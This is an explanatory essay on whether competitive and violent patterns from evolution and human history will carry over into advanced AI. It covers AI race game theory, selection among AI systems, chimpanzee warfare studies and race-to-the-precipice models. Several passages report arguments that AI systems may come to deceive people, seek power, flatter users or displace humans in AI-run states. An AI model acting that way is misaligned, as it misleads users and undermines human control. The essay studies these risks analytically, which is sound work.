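# Whether humanity's patterns of conflict and competition will carry over into advanced AI

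## What it would mean for old conflicts to carry over into AI

Animals eat one another and fight over mates and territory. Human communities have fought over land, and modern states buy weapons in peacetime because their neighbours do. Some philosophers, biologists and computer scientists argue that the same pressures will shape advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Carry-over means that such a pattern reappears in how people build or use AI, or in how AI systems behave. Whether to expect this is partly a question for evolutionary biology and partly one for game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

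Suppose two companies have each nearly finished a powerful new AI model. Each would like three more months to test its model for dangerous behaviour, but suspects that the other will release immediately, win the customers and investors, and use its new model to build the next one sooner. Both would rather both wait than both rush, but they may both rush anyway, even if nobody involved is reckless or cruel.

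People in the industry describe their own position in much this way. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in July 2026 by employees of the leading AI companies, with 1,386 signatures, says that every company and every country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026). The statement is good evidence of what they believe about their rivals but weaker evidence that they have no choice, since a company in a hurry has an obvious reason to say it has to be.

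### Three claims that need separate evidence

Arguments that human conflict will carry over into AI often fail to distinguish three claims. The first is that people will compete over AI as they have competed over land and weapons. This claim is about companies and governments, with AI as a prize or a tool, and it could be true even if AI never acted on its own.

Another possibility is that AI systems will themselves become competitive or predatory. How likely this is depends on how the terms are defined. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) calls behaviour selfish when it helps a system spread its own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. An AI that puts someone out of work by automating a task will often qualify. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) extends the term to AIs that help people build more intelligent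 but less interpretable AIs, because this reduces human control. Under such a broad definition, even the power loom would come close to counting as selfish. Predation is narrower. It means gaining by consuming or taking from another party, rather than by trading with it or competing with it for something else. Hendrycks also expects AI systems to deceive people and seek power, but that is a much stronger prediction, and the broad definition of selfishness does not support it.

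Another claim is that competition will steer the outcome whatever anyone wants. *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, a 2023 opinion article in Scientific American, describes two hypothetical states run by AI, in which humans no longer contribute much to the economy. One state devotes itself to its citizens' pleasures. The other spends less on its citizens and more on resources and technology, grows stronger, and may in time take over its neighbour and dispense with its own humans too. This could happen without any citizen of either state wanting it. But the scenario depends on the stronger state being able to turn its extra wealth into conquest. If territory took far fewer resources to hold than to seize, the first state could survive and keep devoting itself to its citizens' pleasures.

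Any of these claims can be true without the others. The United States and the Soviet Union raced to build nuclear warheads, though the warheads had no ambitions of their own. A developer with no rivals could still train an aggressive system by mistake. And competition could take decisions out of human hands even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked, because each owner would have to ask for whatever kept it in business. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish competitive deployment from autonomous misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals that its makers did not intend. They add that evidence for one step of a pathway does not automatically support the rest. For example, a hurried product launch is evidence that companies compete, but it tells us very little about whether the product itself will be aggressive.

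### Why a pattern comes back

If some pattern of conflict does reappear in AI, it matters why, because a remedy that works for one cause can be useless against another.

People may bring their patterns of conflict to AI. They inherit dispositions from ancestors who lived by competing, and they keep those dispositions when they acquire new tools. The Scientific American article grants that AI may have no desire of its own to dominate, but argues that humans certainly do. On this view, the immediate danger comes from hybrids, such as a company with a human owner and machine-run operations. If so, the remedy is to limit the people in command through courts, elections or divided control. Making the machines more obedient would not help, because an obedient machine would still serve a domineering owner.

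A pattern can also return because the incentives behind it return, as with the two companies. Even if gentler people replaced both chief executives, each company would still lose customers by waiting alone. Changing what each side stands to gain or lose would help, for example through a law that binds both, an inspection that lets each see that the other is waiting, or a penalty for going early.

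AI systems could also learn conflict by imitation, a cause that matters much less for lions. Companies train language models on vast amounts of human writing, which contains many feuds, frauds and wars. A model could reproduce patterns of conflict from this writing even if it gains nothing by fighting and has no ancestors that fought. Those patterns could then pass from one system to the next, since, as Hendrycks notes, later AIs may imitate earlier ones. The place to intervene is training, where developers choose which texts to include and which behaviour to reward.

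A rough way to tell these causes apart is to vary one factor and hold the rest constant. If new people in the same position behave as the old ones did, that suggests the incentives are responsible. Disposition is the more likely cause if the same people go on fighting after their position has changed. Copying can be tested more cleanly, at least in principle, because a developer can train two otherwise identical models on different texts, while nobody can run a comparable experiment on a nation.

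The causes can also reinforce one another. A model might learn to bluff from its training data, and customers might then favour it because bluffing makes it look competent. Cleaning the data would remove that source of bluffing but not the customers' preference, so they would also favour the next model that learned to bluff some other way.

### Selection without genes

That last case is an example of natural selection, in which a population changes because some variants persist or spread more than others and pass on their traits. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection, and Hendrycks applies them to AI.

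- Variation: the members of the population differ from one another.
- Retention, or inheritance: later members tend to resemble earlier ones.
- Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

Natural selection requires variation, inheritance and differences in fitness, but it does not require genes or even reproduction. AI systems vary in their goals and abilities. New versions resemble old ones because developers modify existing models, and even when they train a model from scratch, they usually reuse earlier designs, data and training environments. An AI system is fit to the extent that people keep, copy and deploy it. How long selection takes depends on the number of generations, and generations of software can be short.

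Selection can make a behaviour more widespread without changing any individual. Suppose two AI assistants start with equal numbers of users, and the ratio of their user numbers shifts by ten per cent a month in favour of the one that flatters. After two years the ratio is 1.1 to the 24th power, or about 9.8 to 1. The flatterer then has 91 per cent of the users, though neither assistant has become more flattering.

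Lewontin's three conditions establish only that some variants will displace others, not which ones. Hendrycks allows for this when he lists both being useful and merely appearing useful among the traits that could help an AI spread. In his own example, the web browser, selection gave people better products. Internet Explorer had Microsoft's monopoly behind it, but it grew slow and insecure compared with its rivals, and people stopped using it. Microsoft's replacement, Edge, shares its underlying technology with Google's Chrome. Whether selection produces anything like predation therefore depends on what buyers reward and what they can detect.

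### Two games that look alike

Selection explains how traits spread, but we need some game theory to explain why the two companies might still reach an outcome neither wants, even though both can reason and see it coming.

A payoff is a number that ranks how good an outcome is for a player. A dominant strategy is a choice that gives a player a better payoff than the alternative whatever the other player does. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by switching alone. Call the companies A and B, and write A's payoff first. In a prisoner's dilemma the payoffs might be these:

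| | B tests longer | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| A tests longer | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A releases early | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B tests, A gets 4 by releasing and 3 by testing. If B releases, A gets 2 by releasing and 1 by testing. Releasing early is A's dominant strategy, and B's by the same reasoning. In the only equilibrium, both release and get 2 each, though each would get 3 if both tested.

Now change one comparison. Suppose that releasing an untested model is dangerous enough to its own maker that winning the race is worth less than a world in which both companies test. The result is a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone:

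| | B tests longer | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| A tests longer | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A releases early | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Neither company has a dominant strategy here, because each does best by matching the other's choice to test or release. There are two equilibria, and a lack of trust keeps the companies out of the better one.

How much A needs to trust B depends on the payoffs. If A thinks B will test with probability p, A expects 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p, from testing and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from releasing. Testing is the better bet when p is above one half. But if testing while B releases would ruin A, so that the payoff is −7 instead of 1, p has to exceed 0.9. The game is still a stag hunt, yet a sensible company might rush. In the prisoner's dilemma, A expects 1 + 2p from testing and 2 + 2p from releasing, so releasing is better by 1 however trustworthy B may be.

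*Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that people who favour a national race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the work humans can, treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a description the paper rejects. It also cautions that only the order of its payoffs matters, not their size. The order is enough to find the equilibria, but not to determine how much trust the players need. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes a race between states to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, as a stag hunt, because the dangers of such a race would make each state prefer mutual restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

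These papers concern states, and their conclusion may not apply to companies. A state that loses control of a dangerous system suffers much of the damage at home, whereas a company suffers only part of it and everyone else bears the rest. So governments could be in a stag hunt while the companies they govern are in a prisoner's dilemma. The tables also show a single round, but companies release one model after another. Repetition can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side can punish a defection in the next round. It works less well if one side expects a lead so large that there will be no next round.

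### The argument's short history

The worry that competition could spoil the long-run future predates most of today's AI companies. In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that evolution left to itself could go on producing complex and intelligent forms of organisation while eliminating everything that people care about, and that under some conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent this. In 2014 the essayist Scott Alexander applied similar reasoning to markets, armies and governments. He described multipolar traps, in which anyone who will not sacrifice a shared value for a competitive advantage loses out to those who will. Hendrycks applied the argument to AI systems, treating them as a population under selection. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi gave the name "evolutionary future" to one that competition produces and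 almost no one would have chosen. His version is the most guarded, because he argues only that anyone very confident of avoiding this outcome must also be very confident that something will hold competition in check. He does not forecast whether such a future will come about.

### The situation in late 2026

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, now lead the field. The best models that anyone can download and run are Chinese, and they are some months behind. Because AI does a growing share of the leading companies' own research, a company can use a short lead to get further ahead, which makes that lead more valuable than it used to be.

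On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the heads of four rival laboratories came out in favour within nine hours: Amodei, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead China, because beyond that point Chinese projects would pull ahead. So competition between states limits how far competing companies can slow down. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thought that the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

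In either table above, a company that intends to release early still does better if its rival tests, so it has a reason to praise restraint in both games. The September statements therefore don't prove that the companies are in a stag hunt and need only trust one another. David Sacks, a former official in the Trump administration, voiced the suspicion that such praise is insincere when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government.

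A step that would reveal a company's haste is better evidence than a statement. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees, with offices, badges and laptops, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. If the companies agree to share what the evaluators find, rivals could learn whether a company is waiting, though the evaluators cannot make it wait.

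## How evolution produces predation, contests and war

The payoff tables above describe two parties who want the same thing and choose between two options, but much of the conflict in nature does not fit this description. A lion that kills a zebra is not competing with it, and chimpanzees that kill a lone stranger may gain nothing that day. Biologists therefore distinguish predation between species, contests within a species, and coalitional killing, in which members of one group jointly kill members of another. Anyone who expects nature's conflicts to carry over into AI has to say which kind they mean, because each suggests a different analogy.

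A criminal who uses AI to empty pensioners' bank accounts is like a predator that needs its prey, since he has nothing against pensioners and would be worse off without them. Two companies competing for the same customers are more like two stags competing for the same hinds, because each wants the prize and would rather get it without a fight. A government that destroyed a neighbour's data centres for fear of what the neighbour might build in them would be more like a raiding chimpanzee, because it would gain by facing a weaker neighbour later.

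Predation, contests and war can overlap. In February 2019 researchers in Gabon followed 27 chimpanzees who behaved as if on a territorial patrol but found no neighbours. On the way home 18 of them ran into about five gorillas. According to *Lethal coalitionary attacks of chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) on gorillas*, about nine males surrounded the adult male gorilla and hit him until he retreated, and one of them ended up holding a gorilla infant. The chimpanzees attacked another species, as predators do, but used the tactics they use against other chimpanzees.

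### Predators and prey

Richard Dawkins and John Krebs set out the theory of evolutionary arms races in 1979. When foxes eat the slower rabbits, the next generation of rabbits is faster on average. Slow foxes then go hungry, so foxes get faster too. After many generations, both may run much faster than their ancestors without the foxes catching a larger share of the rabbits.

Dawkins and Krebs thought that prey would tend to keep ahead of predators because the rabbit is running for its life and the fox only for its dinner, which they called the life-dinner principle. A fox that loses a chase can still have cubs next spring, but a rabbit that loses one will have no more young. Genes for slow fleeing should therefore disappear faster than genes for slow chasing.

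The principle holds only loosely. A fox loses little when one chase fails, but these losses add up over its lifetime. Some prey are also dangerous. Certain newts carry enough poison to kill most animals that eat them, so a snake that attacks one also risks its life. The ecologist Peter Abrams argued in 1986 that predators need not become better hunters when their prey become better at escaping. If rabbits become very hard to catch, a fox may do better to hunt voles.

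The principle's more important limit for AI is that it depends on inheritance, and people who lose their savings to an AI-run scam need not leave fewer descendants. They become harder to fool only if they learn from the loss or somebody improves their software. The scammer loses almost nothing when an attempt fails and can try again at once, so without inheritance the same unequal stakes can favour the attacker.

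### Contests over a prize

Animals of the same species often settle disputes without serious injury, even when they have the weapons to kill. Red deer stags roar at each other and walk side by side before they lock antlers, and many contests go no further. In "The Logic of Animal Conflict" (1973), John Maynard Smith and George Price showed that advantage to the individual could explain such restraint, which biologists used to explain as good for the species. The simplest version of their idea is the hawk-dove game.

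Two animals of equal strength compete for a prize worth 4 units of fitness. A hawk fights until it wins or is injured, which lowers its fitness by 10. A dove displays, but runs away if the other attacks. When two hawks meet, each is equally likely to win the prize or be injured, so each expects half of 4 minus half of 10, or −3. A hawk takes the whole prize from a dove. Two doves get 2 each on average.

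| Payoff to | against a hawk | against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| a hawk | −3 | 4 |
| a dove | 0 | 2 |

If a share p of the population are hawks, a hawk's average payoff is −3p + 4(1 − p), or 4 − 7p, and a dove's is 2(1 − p), or 2 − 2p. These are equal when p is 0.4. If p is 0.2, a hawk gets 2.6 and a dove 1.6, so hawks spread. If p is 0.7, a hawk gets −0.9 and a dove 0.6, so hawks decline. Either way, the share of hawks returns to 0.4.

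At that point the average payoff is 1.2, compared with 2 if all were doves. But a population of doves cannot last, because the first hawk to appear would get 4 from every encounter. Selection therefore preserves fighting even though it makes the population as a whole worse off.

This game differs from both of the games that the two AI companies might be playing. In the prisoner's dilemma the best reply to an aggressive opponent is aggression, but here it is retreat, because the loss from injury is so large. If that loss were 2 instead of 10, two hawks would expect 1 each, which is better than the 0 a dove gets by running away. Fighting would then be the better choice against any opponent, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. In general, the stable share of hawks is the value of the prize divided by the loss from injury, and once the loss falls below the value, everyone fights. Technology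 that protects fighters can therefore produce more fighting. For example, a state that sends drones instead of pilots reduces its own loss from injury, but not that of the people on the ground.

Maynard Smith and Price also considered retaliators, which behave like doves until another animal attacks and then fight back. Retaliators get 2 from one another, while a hawk among them gets −3 and cannot spread. But doves do just as well as retaliators in such a population, and if their share drifted by chance above five-sevenths, hawks could invade again.

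Another rule, which Maynard Smith studied later, is to fight for territory one already holds and give way on anyone else's. If every animal follows it, none fight and the average payoff is 2. An animal that always fights among them gets 4 as the owner and −3 as the intruder, which averages 0.5 if it is in each role equally often. Both rules are conditional strategies, under which an animal fights in some circumstances and not in others.

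### Raiding when the odds are lopsided

The hawk-dove game assumes an even match. If the attacker instead has a chance w of winning, it gains 4w − 10(1 − w) on average by attacking an opponent who fights back, which is positive only when w is above 10/14, or about 0.71. The result is −3 at even odds, as before, and 3.3 with a 95 per cent chance of winning.

The leading explanation of why chimpanzees kill their neighbours is the imbalance-of-power hypothesis, which emphasises the attackers' advantage in numbers. In *Killer species*, Wrangham (2004) argues that such killing benefits the attackers when competition for resources is intense and they run little risk. All animals compete for resources, so the low risk explains more. Chimpanzees live in communities but travel in parties that change size throughout the day, partly because food is patchy, so a large party sometimes finds a neighbour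 alone. Several males can then hold the victim down while others bite and beat him, and the attackers usually escape unhurt. The killing leaves the neighbours with one fewer fighter in later disputes over territory.

Observations of chimpanzees fit this account well. *Violent Cousins* (Wilson and Glowacki, 2017) reviews 99 killings from long-term studies, 62 of them between communities. In those 62, attackers outnumbered victims by a median of eight to one, and about half of the victims were infants. When many males are present on both sides, they scream and charge a great deal but rarely kill. When experimenters played recordings of a single unfamiliar male to wild chimpanzees, the listeners advanced only if their party included at least three males.

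Comparisons with other animals support this explanation. Redtail monkeys defend territories and chase intruders, but they do not kill their neighbours. Wrangham argues that monkeys and bonobos don't kill their neighbours because their groups are more stable and rarely leave an individual exposed. Wolves do kill their neighbours, and in Denali National Park in Alaska 90 per cent of these killings happened in winter, when a lone wolf is forty times more likely to meet a party of three or more.

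The hypothesis also requires that killing bring some benefit, and until recently the evidence for that was indirect. Between 1998 and 2008 the chimpanzees of Ngogo, in Uganda's Kibale National Park, killed 21 members of neighbouring groups. In 2009 they moved into an area where 13 of the victims had lived, enlarging their territory by 22 per cent. Wood, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression*, compared the three years before the expansion with the three years after. Births rose from 15 to 37, and an infant's chance of dying before the age of three fell from 41 to 8 per cent. Fruit within the territory had not become more plentiful, which rules out one rival explanation. But the study covers only one expansion by one community, with no comparison group. The gain could have come partly from extra food and partly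 from having fewer neighbours left to kill infants.

Human foragers raid in much the same way as chimpanzees. They typically hide near an enemy camp before dawn, kill one or two people and flee. But Wilson and Glowacki note that people can win captives and prestige as well as land, so a human raider may accept risks that a chimpanzee would not. A culture can therefore increase the rewards of raiding by honouring its warriors.

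### The split at Ngogo

Sandel, He and colleagues (2026), in *Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees*, used 30 years of observations to trace how the Ngogo community later split in two. For two decades its members had moved freely between a Western and a Central cluster. On 24 June 2015 a Western party heard Central chimpanzees nearby, went quiet and then ran, and the Central chimpanzees chased them. By 2018 the clusters had become two groups with separate territories. Over the following years, the Western group made 24 attacks on the Central group, killing at least seven mature males and 17 infants.

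The true toll may be higher. Scientific American's *Two hundred chimpanzees are embroiled in a ‘civil war’* reports that another 14 adolescent or adult Central males disappeared without having looked ill, and that at least two more attacks have occurred since 2024. Some of the dead had been companions of chimpanzees on the other side. *What can a chimpanzee civil war teach us about ourselves?* (Dunn, 2026) includes a 2013 photograph of two friends, Garrison and Morton, sitting together. Garrison went with the Western group and Morton with the Central group, and Western chimpanzees killed Morton in 2024.

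When the group split, the attackers had 83 members to the Central group's 107, according to UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World’s Largest Known Chimpanzee Community* (2026). They have since overtaken the Central group in numbers and territory, apparently without losing any members, according to Prothom Alo's *Scientists stunned as chimpanzees turn on friends in killing spree*. The smaller group's success is consistent with the imbalance-of-power hypothesis, which concerns how many chimpanzees from each side are present at an encounter rather than the total size of each group. A smaller group that stays together can outnumber the members of a larger, more scattered group that it meets.

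Aaron Sandel, who led the study, suspects that the community came under strain from its unusual size, competition over food and mates, changes of alpha male, and the deaths of adults who had linked the two clusters. He also suggests that if chimpanzees can reach this point without language, ethnicity or ideology, those markers may be secondary in human wars too. One well-documented case is weak support for that suggestion. Genetic evidence suggests that such splits happen about once in 500 years, and the only earlier report, from Gombe in Tanzania in the 1970s, involved chimpanzees that researchers had fed. Ngogo shows that lethal hostility can arise without cultural markers, but not how much those markers matter in a species that has them. Sandel cautions against calling the conflict a civil war.

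### Generosity at home, hostility abroad

A raider takes a personal risk, but the whole group shares the gain, including those who did not fight, so selection would seem to favour staying at home. The economist Samuel Bowles, working at first with Jung-Kyoo Choi, proposed that war and generosity within groups evolved together. In their 2007 model, people can inherit altruism, which means helping fellow members in ways that leave the helper worse off, and parochialism, which means hostility to outsiders. Each trait is a handicap on its own, but the two can spread together because parochialism leads to conflicts between groups, and groups of parochial altruists tend to win them.

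A simplified example shows how war can increase the share of altruists in a population. Group A has 80 altruists and 20 selfish members, and group B has 20 altruists and 80 selfish members. Each selfish member leaves one child and each altruist leaves 0.9 on average. In the next generation, A has 72 altruists and 20 selfish members, and B has 18 and 80. The altruists' share has fallen within each group, and from 50 to 47 per cent overall. Now suppose that A defeats B, kills half of B's members, and replaces them with its own young, who have the same proportion of altruists as the rest of A. Altruists then make up about 63 per cent of the two groups combined. But if both groups had begun with 50 altruists and 50 selfish members, the war would not have changed the altruists' share, whichever side won.

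So the model works only if groups fight often enough and differ enough in how cooperative they are. Segovia-Cuéllar and Del Savio (2021), in *On the use of evolutionary mismatch theories in debating human prosociality*, accept that human groups might have differed enough, for example because they punished members who did not conform. They are more doubtful that groups fought often enough, and point out that researchers hotly dispute whether the human past was violent. Bowles estimated in 2009 that war caused about 14 per cent of deaths in the foraging populations for which he had data, which in his model was enough to support altruism that considerably reduced the altruist's own fitness. If the true figure was much lower, the model's logic still holds, but it is a much weaker account of what happened in human history.

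### How old is war?

The dispute over how long humans have waged war is partly about definitions. If war requires generals and fortifications, it is recent. Glowacki (2024), in *The controversial origins of war and peace*, defines war as coalitions from one group killing members of another, a definition that can also apply to other species.

Wrangham, the primatologist Michael Wilson and the historian Azar Gat argue that war in this sense has deep roots. Some trace it to the last common ancestor of humans, chimpanzees and bonobos, 6 to 9 million years ago. Others think chimpanzees and humans developed it separately, under similar pressures. Proponents of deep roots cite raiding by chimpanzees and surveys of recent foragers, one of which found that 90 per cent of societies had war more often than "rarely or never". Death rates from intergroup violence are also similar, with a median of about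 165 per 100,000 a year among hunter-gatherers and a range of 69 to 287 among chimpanzees.

The anthropologists Douglas Fry and Brian Ferguson argue that war is a recent development, which became common only after people settled down, accumulated things worth taking and acquired leaders who could organise an attack. Mobile foragers had little to plunder and could move away from trouble. Fry and Patrik Söderberg counted 148 killings in accounts of 21 mobile forager societies, and classed only about a third as killings between groups. Archaeologists have found no unambiguous sign of war from before about 14,000 years ago. Ferguson attributes much of the violence among chimpanzees to human disturbance. Bonobos are as closely related to us as chimpanzees are, and nobody has reported a killing between bonobo groups.

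Glowacki has published with both Wrangham and Wilson, so he is hardly neutral, but he criticises both camps. His most damaging criticism is of Fry and Söderberg's count. When an account of a society described warfare but no specific death, they recorded zero war deaths and treated that as evidence of peace. They counted the Yukaghir of Siberia as having no war, although the source describes them as always on the lookout for two neighbouring peoples in order to kill them. Fry and Söderberg also left out 13 killings that many researchers would count as intergroup violence, and including them raises the intergroup share from 34 to 43 per cent.

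The lack of older skeletons with battle injuries is also weak evidence against early war. Most African human remains from the relevant period are teeth and fragments, and in one study of later battle victims, only about one arrow in three had damaged bone. One of the earliest large cemeteries, at Jebel Sahaba in the Nile Valley, is more than 13,000 years old, and 41 of its 61 skeletons show injuries. A comparison of long-term study sites found no relation between human disturbance and how often chimpanzees kill one another.

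Glowacki argues, against the deep-roots camp, that we can learn little from living apes about an ancestor that died out millions of years ago. Chimpanzees in western Africa seem to kill less than those in the east, and chimpanzees and bonobos became very different within about 2 million years of splitting. This weakens the claim that people inherited war from an ape. It weakens Wrangham's position much less, because he treats such inheritance as an explanation of last resort and argues that similar ecology produced similar behaviour. Glowacki also objects to descriptions of early foragers as constantly at war. In southern Africa, people traded eggshell beads across 3,000 kilometres for nearly 20,000 years. He concludes that small-scale war is older than farming and that cooperation between groups is also part of our evolutionary past.

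That seems the best reading of the evidence, though it doesn't settle how common early war was. Neither camp has a simple explanation of what starts wars. In the Nile Valley, for instance, the earlier, sparser populations had more violent injuries than the later, denser ones, the opposite of what we would expect if crowding were enough to cause war.

### Aggression is not one trait

Both camps sometimes write as if a species were either aggressive or peaceful. Majolo, Wakes and Ruta (2026), in *Origins of violence*, tested whether different kinds of aggression evolve together. They collected data on five behaviours in 100 primate taxa (species or subspecies), including humans: mild aggression within groups, mild aggression between groups, killing adults within the group, killing adults of other groups, and killing infants. Infanticide occurred in 65 per cent of the taxa, killing adults of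 other groups in 22 per cent and killing adults within the group in 19 per cent.

The lethal kinds of aggression tended to occur together. After accounting for shared ancestry, the estimated correlation between killing adults inside and outside the group was 0.52, and infanticide correlated with these at 0.48 and 0.44. The estimated correlations between mild and lethal aggression ranged from −0.32 to 0.26, and none could be distinguished from zero. Bonobos illustrate how frequent mild aggression need not mean more killing, since their males are aggressive towards one another more often than chimpanzee males are.

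These results are less firm than they may look. Majolo and colleagues could record only whether each kind of killing had ever occurred in a species, so one confirmed case counts the same as routine raiding. People have watched few species long enough to see rare events, and even the correlations among lethal behaviours have wide margins of error. Still, the study does not support the idea that frequent squabbling leads to killing. Similarly, seeing AI companies undercut one another or AI agents haggle aggressively gives little reason to expect lethal conflict.

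### Whether the conditions will be there for AI

Much of this research treats aggression as conditional. *The evolutionary anthropology of war* (Glowacki, Wilson and Wrangham, 2020) argues that war is a strategy that emerges from several psychological mechanisms, all sensitive to circumstances, rather than from a single instinct. McDermott's *An evolutionary perspective on the current wars* similarly argues that evolution gave people the capacity for war, while circumstances determine when they use it. Societies can therefore live in peace for generations without any change in human nature, and a long history of war does not make future war inevitable. For the same reason, a peaceful period is weak evidence about what will happen once circumstances change.

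People who use AI already have the capacity for war, so the risk depends on whether AI recreates the circumstances that lead to it. Wrangham expects little violence between evenly matched neighbours, but a large lead in military AI might leave them badly mismatched. Automated weapons could also reduce the attacker's losses. Other changes could make war less likely, for example if trade made a neighbour more valuable alive and prosperous than defeated.

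AI systems did not evolve in competing bands, and they don't need fruit or mates. For them to fight as chimpanzees do, something else would have to give them both the ability to act together against a rival and a reason to want the rival gone. Training or market selection might do so. Power alone would not be enough, because an AI system that could destroy a rival at no risk but would gain nothing from its absence meets only one of Wrangham's two conditions.

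## Why developers in a race take risks they would rather avoid

AI developers can endanger themselves and everyone else without any hostility toward each other. The two companies in the earlier payoff tables wanted only customers and a head start. They had just two options, to test for longer or to release early, but a real developer can cut its safety work by a little or a lot. To see how much it would cut, we need a model in which the amount of safety work can vary.

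In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled an AI race, meaning a contest to reach some level of AI capability first. In their model, taking care slows developers down. Several later models build on theirs.

### How much safety a team gives up

Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and some maximum, µ. It then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, regardless of the other teams' precautions. If the AI doesn't work as intended, there is a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.8 has a one in five chance of causing one.

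A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, teams do not mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, µ and enmity are both 1, and neither team knows how capable it or its rival is. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. But a team that lowers its safety to 0.9 raises its chance of winning to about 0.595 and its expected payoff to about 0.54 (0.9 × 0.595). Its rival has the same reason to lower its own safety. They stop when both have reached 0.5, because a further cut to 0.4 would reduce a team's expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.24. The chance of disaster is then 50 per cent, and each team's expected payoff is half what it would have been if both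 had chosen complete safety.

The general result takes only a little algebra. With n teams at the same safety level s, a small cut of size ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more than losing, so the cut gains the team εse/µ. It also costs ε/n, because the team would have won one time in n anyway and now wins with a more dangerous AI. The two balance when

s = µ/(en),

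and teams choose complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Doubling either the enmity or the number of teams therefore halves the safety level, unless the teams have some safety to spare. A higher µ makes teams more careful, because differences in skill then matter more and cutting corners gains less. With two teams and a µ of 1, both choose complete safety once enmity falls to 0.5. So the danger comes largely from how much each team minds losing.

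### Why it can be dangerous to know your rivals

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
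| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows its own capability but not its rivals' takes risks if it is weak and can be careful if it is strong. But a weak team seldom wins, because all its rivals would have to be even weaker, so most of these risks have no effect.

When everyone's capability is public, the leader's level of safety depends on the size of its lead. Suppose enmity is 1 and the leader is 0.3 ahead. The runner-up gets nothing if it loses, so it would drop all its precautions if that were enough to win. To stay ahead, the leader has to lower its safety to 0.3, which means a 70 per cent chance of disaster. Two highly capable teams that would each have been careful without knowing how they compared may therefore take large risks once they learn that they are close.

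Making capability public adds more risk as skill becomes more important. If µ, the importance of skill, doubles from 2 to 4, with two teams and an enmity of 1, the risk falls from 33 to 8 per cent when capability is private but only from 42 to 23 per cent when it is public. This is because a higher µ makes it very unlikely that both teams are weak, but they can still easily be close in capability.

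Teams' knowledge of each other's capabilities can sometimes lower the risk. When µ and enmity are both 0.5, two teams run a 78 per cent risk if each knows only its own capability, and 67 per cent if each also knows the other's. Adding teams can also lower the risk if capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. With a µ of 10 and an enmity of 1, the risk is 1.3 per cent for two teams and 0.5 per cent for five, because the most capable of five teams is rarely weak enough to take risks.

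The information in the model is about capability, and no team can see how careful its rivals are before choosing its own precautions. The model therefore doesn't show that AI companies should hide their safety work. Publishing a test score that reveals a close race might do harm, but the model doesn't cover letting outside evaluators confirm that a rival is still testing. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust one another enough to reach an agreement.

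### When luck helps to decide the winner

The highest score always wins in this model, even if the lead is tiny, but real research depends partly on luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, therefore gave the weaker side a chance. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

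where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, rather than enmity, and m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 50 per cent chance of winning when m is 0, 62 per cent when it is 5, 73 per cent when it is 10 and 99 per cent when it is 50.

States have little reason to cut corners in a race decided mostly by luck, so risk generally rises with decisiveness, meaning as luck matters less. Luck also affects whether public knowledge of each state's position makes the race safer. A state that learns it is hopelessly behind may stop taking risks, whereas one that only fears it is behind may gamble. In one of the simulations, public knowledge was safer than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) was below about 6 and more dangerous above that.

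Emery-Xu and colleagues use the Cold War to illustrate the value of information. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The United States believed it was far behind and hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Honest Soviet figures might have prevented the rush, though this is an example of a state buying more weapons rather than taking less care in developing them.

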